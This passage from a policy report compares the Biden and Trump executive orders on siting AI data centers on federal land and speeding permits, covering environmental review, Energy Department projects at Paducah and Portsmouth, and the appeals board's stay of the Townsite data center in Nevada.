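# US Plans for AI Data Centers on Federal Land and Faster Permitting

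## What Biden's and Trump's orders tell agencies to do

Data centers are buildings full of computer servers, and US companies want many more of them mainly because of artificial intelligence (AI). Since January 2025, two presidents have ordered federal agencies to make government land available for AI data centers and to issue permits faster. Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14141 on January 14, 2025, six days before leaving office. It offered federal sites to developers who would accept a long list of conditions. Donald Trump revoked it on July 23, 2025, and replaced it with Executive Order 14318, which drops most of the conditions and speeds up federal permits for large data centers on both private and public land.

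An executive order is a president's instruction to federal agencies. It can direct how they use the powers Congress has given them but cannot give them new ones, so much of what each order can do depends on older land and environmental laws.

### Federal land and its managers

Electricity is the main attraction of a federal site. Lawson, Parfomak and Offutt (2026), in *Data Centers and the Electricity Grid*, a report for the Congressional Research Service (the policy research arm of Congress), explain that power plants and transmission lines typically take several years longer to build than data centers do. Some utilities reportedly cannot serve new data centers until that work is finished, and many developers take whatever source of power is fastest. The Energy Department picked 16 possible sites on its own land in 2025, partly because they already had energy infrastructure, according to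 Solar Builder's *DOE ID's 16 federal sites for data center + energy infrastructure development*. Bloomberg's *US Energy Chief Plans to Use Federal Land to Build Data Centers* reported that the department also had thousands of acres to offer and could fast-track permits for reactors and other power plants there. The largest projects need a lot of land, and one in Pennsylvania could cover 700 acres. A developer on federal land can also deal with a single landlord instead of buying parcels from many owners.

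The power advantage varies by site, though. The research organization RAND assessed 17 Energy Department sites and found only moderate potential at most of them (*Evaluating Potential Artificial Intelligence Energy Capacity at Different Data Center Sites*, 2026). In *Legal and Regulatory Considerations for Data Center Development on Federal Land*, written for the law firm Perkins Coie, Doran, Morton and colleagues (2026) also describe demanding Army leases, which run for up to 50 years, give the Army inspection rights and require the developer to restore the land at the end. They think federal land might prove slower to build on than the industry needs.

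The federal government owns roughly 640 million acres, about 28% of the country. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Land Ownership* (2026) gives the breakdown by agency, and three agencies matter most for data centers:

- The Bureau of Land Management (BLM), part of the Interior Department, manages 244.4 million acres, more than 99% of it in Alaska and 11 other western states. By law it has to balance many uses, including grazing, recreation, mining and wildlife. The governing statute is the Federal Land Policy and Management Act of 1976 (FLPMA).
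- The Defense Department owns 8.4 million acres, mostly for training and testing. A separate statute lets it lease property to outsiders under certain circumstances.
- The Energy Department has a relatively small amount of land around its laboratories and former weapons plants. Its leasing powers come from the Atomic Energy Act and the law that created the department.

BLM often grants rights-of-way instead of leases. A right-of-way lets the holder use public land for a purpose such as a power line, pipeline or road in exchange for rent. Vann (2024) notes in *Energy Production on Federal Lands* that BLM often authorizes wind and solar projects this way too.

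### Environmental review under NEPA

Both orders try to shorten reviews under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which makes federal agencies study the environmental effects of their major decisions before taking them. The law is procedural. An agency that finds serious harm may still go ahead, provided it has looked properly. The Congressional Research Service's *National Environmental Policy Act* (2025) describes the levels of review:

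- An environmental impact statement is the full study, for actions likely to have significant effects. It should generally take no more than two years and run to 150–300 pages. The agency must ask for public comment at the start.
- An environmental assessment is a shorter study that decides whether the effects are significant enough to need a full statement. The limits are one year and 75 pages, and the agency sometimes takes comments on a draft.
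- A categorical exclusion is a class of actions that an agency has found normally harmless, and so exempts from both kinds of study. Agencies generally take comments when they create an exclusion, but typically not when they apply it to a particular project. Most federal actions fall under one.

Since 2023, agencies have also been able to adopt each other's exclusions, as the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Regulatory Tracker* explains. An agency can study a group of similar projects once, in a "programmatic" review, and then look only at what is specific to each site.

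NEPA applies to "major Federal actions", which commonly include issuing permits and funding infrastructure. A private project on private land does not need a NEPA study if it requires no federal permit and receives little or no federal money.

### Biden's order: sites in exchange for conditions

Biden's order, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025), is 21 pages long and sets a date for nearly every step. It covers frontier AI data centers, meaning those able to develop a model that roughly matches or surpasses the state of the art.

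The Defense and Energy Departments each had until February 28, 2025, to find at least three suitable sites, if possible. They were to favor land near high-voltage lines, away from waters that would trigger federal permit requirements, and in places without persistent air pollution problems. By March 15, BLM was to list land where companies could build clean power plants for these data centers and to mark out at least five zones for geothermal power. The order did not offer BLM land for the data centers themselves.

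The two departments were then to hold a competition, inviting proposals by March 31, closing submissions within 30 days and announcing winners by June 30. They would ask applicants for a construction timetable, a description of their planned AI training, and financing and security plans. The selection criteria included labor standards, such as paying prevailing wages, and plans to avoid raising other customers' electricity bills. At least one winner was to be a consortium of small or medium-sized organizations, if a qualified one applied.

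Winners could then apply to lease a site and own what they built on it. The target was to start construction by January 1, 2026 and reach full operation by December 31, 2027. In return, the departments were to write these conditions into the leases:

- **Clean power.** The developer had to secure enough new clean generation to meet the data center's needs, matched hour by hour. Nuclear, geothermal, wind, solar and hydroelectric plants all counted, and so did fossil-fuel plants that capture and store at least 90% of their carbon dioxide. Hourly matching is a strict test. A solar farm might produce as much electricity in a year as the data center uses, but the developer would still need batteries or another clean source at night.
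- **Costs.** The developer paid for everything: market rent, the agencies' environmental reviews, new transmission lines and the eventual dismantling of the site.
- **Security.** The developer had to meet cyber, physical and supply-chain standards, including for protecting model weights. Weights are the numbers inside an AI model that determine its output, and a thief who copies them can run the model.
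- **Model testing.** The data center's owner or operator had to sign an agreement with the AI Safety Institute, then a body within the Commerce Department. The two would work together on research and on evaluating models developed or run at the site, to assess national-security and other significant risks.
- **Investors.** The developer had to disclose who was financing the project and the AI work done there, and limit the involvement of anyone the departments considered a security risk.
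- **Small firms.** The owner or operator had to plan how to offer startups and small companies any computing capacity not set aside for frontier training or other required uses.

Other terms covered the purchase of American-made advanced chips and the government's access to the models for national-security work. Officials had a good deal of discretion over the conditions, because the departments had to impose them only as far as their legal powers allowed and only where consistent with national defense, national security or the public interest.

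Much of Biden's order also aimed to speed up permitting. Agencies were to aim to issue every construction permit by the end of 2025, or as soon as the law allowed. That left six months after the winners were chosen, half the time NEPA allows for an environmental assessment alone. To make this possible, the Defense Department was to lead one programmatic review of the effects of building and running AI data centers, due when the competition closed or as soon as possible afterwards. Reviews of individual sites would then build on it. Agencies were also to use existing categorical exclusions, adopt suitable ones from each other and propose new ones within 120 days. The exclusions in Trump's order therefore continued an approach Biden had started, though on very different terms.

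The order told agencies to move quickly but also to consult affected Tribal Nations and seek input from state and local governments and communities. It directed the White House budget office to recommend better ways to involve the public in choosing sites.

Every one of these deadlines fell after Biden had left office.

### Trump's order: fewer conditions, more projects

Trump's order, published in the Federal Register as *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), starts with a class of projects, regardless of location, rather than with a search for sites, as Biden's did.

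The order covers data centers that need more than 100 megawatts of new electrical load for AI training or inference. Inference is the everyday running of finished models, so a data center can qualify without working on frontier models. The order also covers what data centers depend on, such as transmission lines, gas pipelines, chips and networking equipment, and the factories that make them. For power, it lists gas, coal, nuclear and geothermal equipment and "any other dispatchable baseload energy sources" (steady supplies that an operator can turn up or down), but not wind or solar.

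To get fast treatment, a project has to be a "Qualifying Project". Any one of four tests is enough:

- its sponsor has committed at least $500 million in capital spending;
- it adds more than 100 megawatts of load;
- it protects national security;
- the Secretary of Defense, the Interior, Commerce or Energy designates it.

The $500 million test makes almost no difference for data centers, because a data center must need more than 100 megawatts to count at all. It matters more for projects like a transformer factory, which may cost a lot but use little power.

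**Categorical exclusions.** Trump's order gave agencies ten days to report which of their existing exclusions could help Qualifying Projects. It also told the Council on Environmental Quality, the White House office that oversees NEPA, to coordinate new ones. Biden had required new exclusions to follow the council's government-wide NEPA regulations. The council withdrew those regulations in April 2025, and Trump's order lets each agency rely on "any sufficient basis" it finds for a new exclusion. A new exclusion can still cover only actions that normally have no significant environmental effect.

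**Federal aid.** Trump's order told the Commerce Department to launch a program of financial support, which could include loans, grants and tax incentives. NEPA already exempts aid from environmental review when the agency lacks substantial control over how the recipient uses it. The order tells agencies to presume they lack such control when federal aid covers less than 50% of a project's total cost. The law firm Sheppard Mullin expects this to encourage funding of up to 49.9%.

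Trump's order uses FAST-41, a federal program that publishes permit schedules for large projects and coordinates the agencies involved. The program's director may post a Qualifying Project's schedule on a public website within 30 days of an agency reporting the project, and must then move eligible projects into the full program. Biden's order also made FAST-41 available, but for federal sites.

**Pollution rules.** The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) must write or change regulations under the Clean Air Act, the Clean Water Act and the main laws on toxic substances and contaminated sites, wherever they affect Qualifying Projects. It must also identify contaminated land that data centers could reuse. I expect this part of the order to reach more private sites than any other, because states issue many of the permits for data centers' power equipment under these federal laws.

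**Wildlife and water.** Under the Endangered Species Act, agencies must consult federal wildlife officials about actions that could harm protected species. Trump ordered a single consultation on common construction activities over the next ten years, instead of a new one for each project. He gave the Army 180 days to decide whether data centers needed their own nationwide permit, which is a standing approval for a type of work in rivers and wetlands.

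Trump's order directs the Interior and Energy Departments to offer sites after consulting industry and the Commerce Department, citing FLPMA and the Energy Department's land laws as authority. It also directs the Defense Department to lease land competitively. It sets no minimum number of sites and no deadline for offering them. The biggest change is at the Bureau of Land Management (BLM), which can now offer land for a data center itself and not only for its power plant. In June 2026, for example, BLM approved a data center on 88.5 acres in Nevada, according to its *Approved Decision of Townsite Data Center* (2026).

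Trump's order has no equivalent of Biden's conditions on clean power, model testing and small businesses. Industry is the only outside group it tells agencies to consult about land. But other laws still apply, and Doran and colleagues note that the Defense and Energy Departments must consider the interests of local communities and tribes before making land available.

### One project in two places

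Suppose a company plans a 150-megawatt AI data center that costs $2 billion, with $600 million (30%) from federal grants. Its size alone would make it a Qualifying Project under Trump's order.

On private land, the grants do not trigger a NEPA study. They cover less than 50% of the project's cost, so the agency presumes that it does not control the project. If the grants were $1.2 billion, or 60% of the cost, the presumption would not apply and the agency would have to consider how much control it had.

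State and local governments would make most of the remaining decisions, as they do for data centers generally according to the Congressional Research Service's *Data Center Energy Infrastructure* (2025). Federal agencies would be involved only if particular features of the project required their approval. Filling a wetland generally requires a permit from the Army Corps of Engineers, and a new interstate gas pipeline requires a certificate from the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission. Either decision could require its own NEPA review, regardless of how much federal aid the project received. On-site gas turbines would probably need an air permit, most likely from the state.

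If the same data center were on BLM land, the presumption would still cover the grants, but the company would also need BLM's permission to use the site. That permission is a federal decision under BLM's control, so NEPA applies even if the company takes no federal money. BLM can apply a categorical exclusion if one fits, or prepare an assessment or a full statement. It can also make a "determination of NEPA adequacy", a finding that an earlier study already covers the new proposal. The company would pay rent and, in most cases, BLM's processing and monitoring costs, as BLM's *Right-of-Way Fees* describes. It would also still need the state and local permits.

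Biden's order would not have given this company a site in either case. The order's leasing program did not cover private land, and its provisions for BLM land covered only power plants.

### Other orders from 2025

Trump signed several other orders in 2025 that bear on data centers and their permits:

- *Unleashing American Energy*, from January 20, led to the withdrawal of the government-wide NEPA regulations.
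- An order of April 8 on coal told the Energy, Interior and Commerce Departments to explore coal power for AI data centers, as Holland & Knight (2025), a law firm, summarized it, and another section called for wider use of categorical exclusions for coal.
- An order of May 23 on nuclear power and national security told the Energy Department to designate AI data centers at its facilities as critical defense facilities, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Deploys Advanced Nuclear Reactor Technologies for National Security* (2025). It also told the department to choose at least one site for privately funded reactors, with the first running within 30 months, as MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Nuclear Push to Power AI Data Centers* reported.
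- A companion order made fuller use of the Energy Department's authority over reactors still in development, and the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Streamlines Nuclear Reactor Testing* (2025) lists data centers among their possible uses.

The two main orders compare as follows.

| | Biden, Order 14141 (January 2025) | Trump, Order 14318 (July 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| **Land** | Defense and Energy sites for data centers; BLM land for their power plants only | Defense, Energy and Interior sites, including BLM land; faster permits on private land too |
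| **Power source** | New clean power, matched hour by hour | No clean-power condition; covers gas, coal, nuclear, geothermal and other "dispatchable baseload" sources |
| **Environmental review** | Shared programmatic review; existing and new categorical exclusions | Existing and new categorical exclusions; aid below 50% of cost presumed outside NEPA |
| **Public consultation** | Tribes, state and local governments, and communities | Industry only; duties under other laws remain |
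| **Duties concerning AI models** | Security for model weights, government testing, access for national-security uses | None |

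## The case for federal sites, with and without conditions on developers

Biden and Trump gave similar reasons for putting AI data centers on federal land but disagreed about what developers should owe the public in return.

### The shared case

Both administrations put national security first. Biden argued that data centers at home would keep powerful AI systems out of adversaries' hands and stop the country from depending on others for them. "We will not let America be out-built", he said in a statement released with the White House's *President Biden Issues Executive Order to Advance U.S. Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*. ABC News' *Federal government to turn Kentucky uranium plant into AI data center* (2026) reports that the Trump administration treats superiority over China in AI as a top security and economic priority. Trump's energy secretary, Chris Wright, says federal land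 will help "ensure the United States wins the AI race".

That argument supports building anywhere in the United States, including on private land in Texas. The case for federal land in particular rests on what some of the sites already have. The Energy Department owns two former uranium enrichment plants, at Paducah in Kentucky and Portsmouth in Ohio, that used a great deal of electricity, and the lines that supplied it are still there. The department's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026) also lists water, fiber-optic connections and available land at Paducah. According to *Route 23, Ohio* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), an advisory newsletter, the Portsmouth developer said in its own stock-market filing that the plant's closure had freed up capacity on nearby lines.

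At Portsmouth, those lines are expected to supply most of the power for only the first 800 of a planned 10,000 megawatts, or about 8%. The remaining capacity needs new power plants and new lines, as it would anywhere.

Supporters also point out that this land has few other uses. Paducah stopped enriching uranium in 2013. The department expects the cleanup to last until 2065 and cost about $17 billion, partly because of a large plume of contaminated groundwater, according to ABC News.

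The promised jobs are mostly in construction. The department expects about 8,000 construction jobs and 600 permanent ones at Paducah, from an investment of more than $100 billion, or over $160 million for each permanent job. OpenAI's figures for Portsmouth are 35,000 construction jobs and 2,500 permanent ones.

Federal land may also be politically attractive. Officials want to overcome growing local opposition to data centers, according to a press report excerpted in SEJ's *Trump Admin Is Repurposing Federal Land for A.I. Data Centers* (2026).

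### What developers should give in return

Biden's leases would have charged market rent, so developers would have gained speed and a suitable site rather than cheap land. Biden thought the public should get something back, and his order required developers to add new clean power plants. A new data center that simply buys existing clean electricity leaves less of it for other customers, whose power may then come from burning more gas or coal. Requiring new plants was meant partly to avoid raising emissions from the grid and partly to avoid shortages. In *Statement by Vice President Harris on the Executive Order*, Vice President Kamala Harris (2025) also argued that AI's demand for power could advance American leadership in clean-energy technology.

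Tim Fist and Arnab Datta of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had already proposed a trade of this kind in *How to Build the Future of AI in the United States* (2024). They called for "special compute zones" where the government would help companies build very large AI data centers quickly, and the companies would improve their security in return.

Trump revoked Biden's order in a single sentence, without giving a reason. His own order promises faster building "by easing Federal regulatory burdens", and the case against conditions follows from that. Each condition is another term to negotiate, and some rule out the power source a developer would otherwise choose. A developer who dislikes the terms can build on private land instead. On this view, the public gets enough from the private investment, jobs, tax revenue and any surplus electricity.

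The companies involved have welcomed Trump's approach. OpenAI, which plans to rent most of the Portsmouth campus, thanked the administration for its leadership in redeveloping the site. John Heller, chief executive of the engineering contractor Amentum, praised a planned project at Savannah River in South Carolina. Both companies stand to gain from these deals, so their support is weak evidence that the public is getting good terms.

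The clean-power condition, with its hourly matching, is the one most likely to have slowed construction. New nuclear plants almost certainly could not have been ready by the end of 2027, the order's target for full operation. The developers at Paducah and Portsmouth, who are free to choose their power source, have mostly chosen gas. Even with gas, neither campus is due to be finished before 2031.

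### Electricity bills and the Ratepayer Protection Pledge

Trump's officials ask developers for commitments deal by deal. At Portsmouth, for example, the developer has agreed to pay for $4.2 billion of new transmission lines, according to a Department of Energy fact sheet.

They also rely on Trump's nonbinding Ratepayer Protection Pledge, which is meant to keep the cost of powering data centers off other customers' bills. Tamborrino (2026), in *$100B data center campus coming to DOE land in Kentucky*, reported that the White House extended the pledge to several utilities and most Republican governors in July 2026. Three of the companies supplying power to the Paducah campus were among the new signers.

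The department says Paducah will follow the pledge because its "generation and storage capacity" will exceed the campus's needs. The campus needs 1.8 gigawatts, and the plan is to build 2 gigawatts of gas plants and up to 2.6 gigawatts of batteries. *Brookfield, NextEra to Develop $100B Data Center Campus at DOE's Paducah Site* (Patel, 2026) adds these together as 4.6 gigawatts of "dedicated generation", which overstates the surplus because batteries store electricity but do not produce it. With the campus at full load, the gas plants would have 0.2 gigawatts to spare, and less whenever a unit was down for repairs. The batteries could still help other customers by storing cheap power for expensive hours.

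Biden's terms would have been much stricter on emissions. Running a 1.8-gigawatt campus around the clock takes about 16 million megawatt-hours a year. If efficient gas plants supplied all of it, they would emit roughly 6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. Biden's order would have required the developer to capture at least 90% of that or use another clean source.

The two sides are closer on electricity bills than they seem, since both say the developer should pay. Biden would have written this into every lease, while under Trump it depends on individual agreements and state regulators.

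### Did dropping the AI conditions leave a gap?

Under Trump's order, a company can train or run a frontier model on federal land without the model security and government testing that Biden wanted the leases to require.

The testing condition would have covered even models that were only run at the site. If a company had trained a model in Texas and then run it on a federal site, the agreement would have applied to that model.

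The testing condition also had weaknesses. The duty to sign fell on the data center's owner or operator, which is often not the company that makes the models. At Portsmouth, SB Energy will own and operate the buildings and OpenAI will rent them. SB Energy would have had to sign the testing agreement, and officials would have needed extra lease terms to bind OpenAI. A company could also have avoided the condition by staying on private land, where most US data centers are. Biden's order asked for at least six federal sites, if possible.

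This is the best reason to think that rules on AI models should not depend on where the servers stand. Several states now have such rules:

- **California** requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. Its law has been in force since January 2026.
- **New York** will require published frameworks too, and incident reports within 72 hours, from January 2027. The Paypers describes both laws in *New York RAISE Act* (2026).
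- **Illinois** will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

In September 2026, companies signed a set of voluntary commitments with Trump called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Under the accord, six companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026).

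These measures apply to far more AI development than Biden's leases would have. But they rely mainly on companies' own frameworks and private auditors, and do not replace a signed agreement to let a government institute evaluate models. Still, the loss to testing seems modest, because a handful of federal leases would not have covered the whole industry.

The case for conditions on federal sites is stronger for physical security, because guards, suppliers and access to the buildings depend on the site, and a law on AI developers may not cover a landlord such as SB Energy. The Energy Department no longer has to put security terms in its leases, though nothing in Trump's order stops it from doing so.

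### The Energy Department's sites

The department named 16 possible sites in April 2025 and later narrowed them to four: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah and Savannah River (World Nuclear News, *Amentum selected for Savannah River AI project*, 2026). The largest project is now at Portsmouth, which was not one of the four. None of the five sites has an operating data center from this program.

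| Site | Developer | Federal lease | Construction | Expected opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Paducah** | Brookfield, with NextEra for power | Not signed as of late August 2026 | Planned | Complete in 2031 |
| **Portsmouth** | SB Energy, with OpenAI as main tenant | Not signed as of late August 2026 | Some land cleared, no foundations by early November 2026 | First 800 megawatts in 2028, the rest by 2032 |
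| **Savannah River** | Amentum | Chosen in July 2026 to negotiate one | Planned | No date announced with the selection |
| **Oak Ridge** | None; proposals turned down for now | None | None | None |
| **Idaho** | Proposals sought in 2025 | – | – | – |

The lease entries for Paducah and Portsmouth come from Ben Williams, a department spokesman. In late August 2026, Pounds reported in *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge* that the department was turning down the Oak Ridge proposals so it could concentrate on completing and signing those two leases. The department had offered 95 acres near the laboratory and another 150 acres that lie partly inside a national historical park. Williams said the department had not ruled out data centers at Oak Ridge later.

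At Savannah River, Amentum plans a 1-gigawatt data center with 2 gigawatts of power on site, supplied first by gas and later by advanced nuclear reactors. As planned, the project has the clearest power surplus in the program. If the reactors are built, it would also come closest to what Biden wanted.

### Paducah

The department asked for offers for the Paducah site in November 2025 and announced the winners on July 29, 2026. The investment firm Brookfield will develop and run the data center campus. NextEra Energy, a large power company, will build and own the gas plants and batteries and upgrade existing transmission lines. Two local cooperatives will sell the electricity, Big Rivers at wholesale and Jackson Purchase at retail. The city's utility is a "community partner".

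The department describes the investment of more than $100 billion as entirely private. Andy Barr, a Republican congressman from Kentucky, nevertheless thanked Wright for "a long-term commitment from the federal government to back this project". The announcement mentions no federal money, so Barr may have meant the land. Barr also said the state and local officials he spoke to strongly supported the project.

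The two approvals that matter most now are the lease and the power service agreement. The partnership the companies signed in July was evidently not the lease, since the department was still working on the lease a month later. The power service agreement needs approval from the Kentucky Public Service Commission, the state's utility regulator, whose decision will probably matter more for local electricity bills than the nonbinding pledge.

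The department did not name an AI company that would use the campus. Biden's competition would have required applicants to describe the AI training they planned, so a developer that had not yet found a tenant might have struggled to qualify.

The department expects construction to finish in 2031. Tamborrino gives 2032, and says about 1.2 of the 1.8 gigawatts would go to computing. A data center also needs power for cooling and other equipment.

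### Portsmouth

On March 20, 2026, the Department of Energy announced a 10-gigawatt campus at Portsmouth with SB Energy, part of Japan's SoftBank group, and the utility AEP Ohio. The plan included 9.2 gigawatts of gas plants, according to the department's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Ensure Affordable Energy* (2026). Officials held a groundbreaking ceremony the same day. In August, OpenAI agreed to rent about 8 gigawatts for 20 years.

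It is less clear how much of this will be on federal land. The department's fact sheet says it is leasing land to an SB Energy affiliate, and the Department of Energy's April blog post, *Special Report Details World's Largest AI Data Center at Portsmouth Site* (2026), already describes the land as leased. Williams's account from August is later and more specific, so the lease was probably still unsigned then. SB Energy also applied for state permits to fill streams and wetlands on a little over 1,000 acres of private land nearby. Forster (2026) concluded in *OpenAI announces plans to lease much of a proposed data center campus* that the first data centers might not be on the federal site. SB Energy's *FAST-41 Initiation Notice Portsmouth Data Center* puts the complex on about 2,700 acres of private land next to the federal site. OpenAI says the project will use both federal and private land.

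If the first buildings go up on private land, faster permitting will have helped them more than access to federal land. SB Energy used FAST-41 to ask for help with an Army Corps of Engineers permit and said it needed no permitting help from the Energy Department. This example also shows that a developer could easily have avoided Biden's conditions by building on private land next to the federal site.

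The power supply is the larger uncertainty. In November SB Energy said the gas plants were "not yet financed or constructed", according to Cape Fear Advisors. The money is expected to come from a US-Japan investment partnership, through a company that the Commerce Department would partly own, so "privately funded" is a poor description of this part of the project. SB Energy reported no agreement with any government body on funding the plants. A smaller 1.77-gigawatt gas plant at the site was before Ohio's siting board, with hearings due in December 2026 and January 2027.

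SB Energy is also new to this work. It had no data center or gas plant in operation when it filed to go public, as Latitude Media's *Under the hood of SB Energy's IPO filing* points out. Its business was solar power and batteries.

Local terms are still open too. Under a proposed term sheet dated November 18 from Pike County (2026), the company would pay $1.5 billion in place of property taxes if it builds all 17 planned buildings. Only $120 million of that would be due whether or not any building was operating. The county was seeking public comment before making a final agreement.

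### Military bases

In principle, the Defense Department can ask developers for more in return for land than the Energy Department can. Trump's order directs it to lease land for projects that support its own "energy, workforce, and mission needs", so a base could ask for backup power in a lease. The Defense Secretary decides when a lease is necessary or desirable. In October 2025 the Air Force invited proposals for about 3,100 acres on five bases, including Edwards in California and Robins in Georgia. Army leases already carry the inspection and land-restoration duties that Doran and colleagues describe. Developers therefore still face conditions under Trump, but these protect the military's interests and do not deal with AI models.

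### Progress against Biden's dates

No Energy Department project is on course to meet Biden's 2027 target for full operation. Portsmouth's first 800 megawatts are due in 2028, and Portsmouth and Paducah both need until at least 2031 to finish. Choosing developers has also been slower than Biden planned. He allowed three months from opening the competition to announcing winners, but Paducah took about eight.

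The comparison is a little unfair to Trump, because it measures real projects against a timetable that nobody had to meet. Biden's projects could easily have run late too, especially if developers had struggled to find enough clean power. Portsmouth is also so large that its first phase alone would be a big data center. Still, dropping the conditions has not been enough to get a data center running on these sites by the date Biden set.

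## The case that fast approval cuts out the public

Critics of fast permitting use the Townsite data center in Boulder City, Nevada, as their main example. It was the first data center the Bureau of Land Management (BLM) had approved on its land. Local officials at Paducah welcomed a data center on federal land, but Boulder City officials heard about Townsite only after BLM had approved it. "We didn't have a chance to say yes," Mayor Joe Hardy said, according to The Nevada Independent.

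### From solar plant to data center

Townsite began as a solar project in Eldorado Valley, in the Mojave Desert outside Las Vegas. The developer, Townsite Solar 2, proposed a plant of up to 19 megawatts with batteries. BLM held one online public meeting in August 2023, prepared an environmental assessment, found no significant impact and granted a 30-year right-of-way. Nothing happened at the site for about two years, according to the *Notice of Appeal and Petition for Stay* (2026) filed by two conservation groups, the Center for Biological Diversity and the Sierra Club.

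In November 2025 the developer asked BLM to amend the right-of-way so it could build a data center instead. It also asked Boulder City to lease it a city-owned site less than half a mile away. The city's planning commission voted against that proposal in May 2026 after more than three hours of public opposition, according to KTNV's *Boulder City planning commission rejects AI data center proposal*. An online petition against the project had more than 5,900 signatures, the Boulder City Review's *Boulder City Planning Commission rejects plan for data center* reported. The developer said it would keep working through the city's process.

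BLM approved the amended right-of-way on June 26, 2026, using a determination of NEPA adequacy. It prepared no new study and took no public comments. The developer then withdrew its city application before the council could vote, according to E&E News' *Nevada town battles Trump admin over data center*.

Accounts of the site's size and location conflict. BLM's announcement gives 88.5 acres, but the decision papers cited by the environmental groups give 81 acres for the data center and 4 for power lines and access roads. The larger figure matches the size of the city-owned site reported in *Developer withdraws Boulder City data center, signals move to federal land* (Solis, 2026), so BLM probably repeated the wrong number in its announcement. The federal site seems to be inside the city limits, as The Nevada Independent and the environmental groups say. Some reports place it outside, one by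 three miles, but that figure may be the distance to the nearest homes.

BLM concluded that the data center was "essentially like" the solar plant, noting that the two had the same parent company, location and access roads, and that both were industrial uses connected to outside infrastructure. The table compares the two projects, using the project papers that the groups cite. The data center's power demand comes from the Boulder City Review's *Judge halts construction of embattled Boulder City data center on public land*, and the construction periods come from a law firm's account, Beatty Wozniak's *Federal Government Stays First Data Center Project on Federal Lands* (2026).

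| | Solar plant (2023) | Data center (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| **Land** | 76 acres | 81 acres, plus 4 for lines and roads |
| **Electricity** | Generates up to 19 megawatts | Uses 167 megawatts |
| **Batteries** | Up to 35 megawatts | 70 megawatts |
| **Construction period** | 12 months | 18 months |
| **Water for construction** | 25 acre-feet in total | 500,000 gallons (1.5 acre-feet) a day |
| **Water in operation** | 2–3 acre-feet a year | 2,000 gallons a day, or 2.2 acre-feet a year |

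BLM was right that the data center's everyday water use would fall within the solar plant's estimate. The closed cooling system would also need a one-time fill of up to 1.2 acre-feet (about 390,000 gallons) of a water and glycol mixture.

Building the data center, however, would take more than 560 acre-feet of water by the groups' calculation, over 20 times the solar plant's total. That figure may be too high because it assumes the full daily amount is used every day for a year, but even a tenth of it would be more than double what BLM had studied.

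The difference in electricity is larger still. The solar plant would have supplied power, while the data center would use more than three times Boulder City's peak demand. The developer planned to buy this power on the open market rather than from the city's utility, and to use generators in emergencies.

The effect on wildlife habitat changes less, because the solar plant would have taken up much of the same ground. The whole site is habitat for the Mojave desert tortoise, a threatened species. But the data center would add constant noise, more lighting and more people.

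### The appeals board's ruling

Boulder City's council voted unanimously in July to appeal. The city filed on July 23, according to Utah Public Radio's *This Nevada city is appealing a federally-approved data center* (2026), and the two environmental groups filed their own appeal. Both appeals went to the Interior Board of Land Appeals, a panel of administrative judges inside the Interior Department.

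On September 1 the board granted the groups a stay, which suspends BLM's approval until the board decides the appeals. Judge David Gunter wrote that the two projects were "fundamentally dissimilar in ways that affect the environment". He found that the groups would probably win their argument that BLM had acted "arbitrarily or capriciously" in treating the projects as substantially the same (Solis, 2026, *Judge halts data center construction on public land*).

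Gunter also noted that BLM had never analyzed the environmental harms of a data center in any document. This is a serious problem because the shortcut BLM used depends on an earlier study. For the first data center on BLM land, such a study could exist only if BLM had already assessed data centers in general.

The solar plant would have taken 12 months to build and the data center 18, but BLM described both as taking "12 to 18 months". The board said this hid a 50% increase in construction impacts.

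The board then compared the harm from building with the harm from waiting. The developer said a stay would damage the project's reputation in the market and pressure it to abandon the plan. The board treated these as temporary financial losses. It decided that the permanent environmental harm the groups had shown to be likely outweighed them and the city's possible loss of an estimated $2.3 million a year in tax revenue.

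According to Beatty Wozniak, the board considered the national priority on AI infrastructure but applied the same NEPA standard it uses for pipelines and power lines. It also gave the developer some credit for following industry best practices and standards for limiting light pollution. Those commitments could reduce the project's effects but could not replace a study of them.

The developer said it respected the decision and would carry out "a comprehensive environmental review". The Interior Department declined to comment. When the Bureau of Land Management announced the approval in June, it said the project was consistent with Trump's order and reflected the growing role of public lands in supporting infrastructure for new technology and economic growth.

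The ruling supports the critics' main point that BLM approved a new kind of project without properly studying it or asking the public. Opponents still had a way to stop the project, since Interior's own judges suspended the approval in under ten weeks. But an appeal is a poor substitute for a comment period, because opponents had 30 days to file, had to show that the decision harmed them, and were challenging a decision BLM had already made. If BLM had consulted the city before deciding, the two could have discussed the power supply and emergency services.

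The shortcut does not seem to have helped the developer much either. By December 2026, 13 months after asking for the change, the developer had no usable approval. That wait is longer than the usual one-year limit for an environmental assessment.

### BLM's request to cancel its own approval

A few weeks after the stay, BLM asked a judge to set aside the approval so that it could reconsider the application. Groetzinger (2026) reported the request in late October in *Is the Trump administration illegally authorizing data centers on public land?*, an article for the conservation advocacy group Center for Western Priorities.

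It is unclear whether the judge has agreed. The Interior Department's *Chronological Index of Dispositive Orders Issued in Calendar Year 2026* (2026) does not list the Townsite appeals, but its latest entry is from September 30. On December 2, KSBY's *First-ever data center proposed on US public land tests oversight rules* (2026) still described the project as disputed.

The department's appeals office has granted a request like this before. In June 2026, it let BLM withdraw its approval of a land restoration plan in Utah, and BLM said it expected to publish a revised assessment and decision (*Indian Peak Range Restoration Plan decision record vacated and remanded to BLM*).

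If BLM's Townsite approval is set aside, as the agency wants, opponents will probably get a new study but may lose the chance of a final ruling. The board would have little reason to decide an appeal against an approval that no longer existed. BLM could then approve the data center again. Ethan Blevins of the Pacific Legal Foundation, a libertarian law firm, told the Boulder City Review that BLM could add to its assessment, hold another comment period and "go forward regardless of local opposition".

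A good study of Townsite could even make later approvals faster, because BLM would then have an analysis of a data center to rely on, at least for similar projects nearby. In its plan, the developer describes the project as "paving the way" for others in the area.

### Whether a right-of-way can cover a data center

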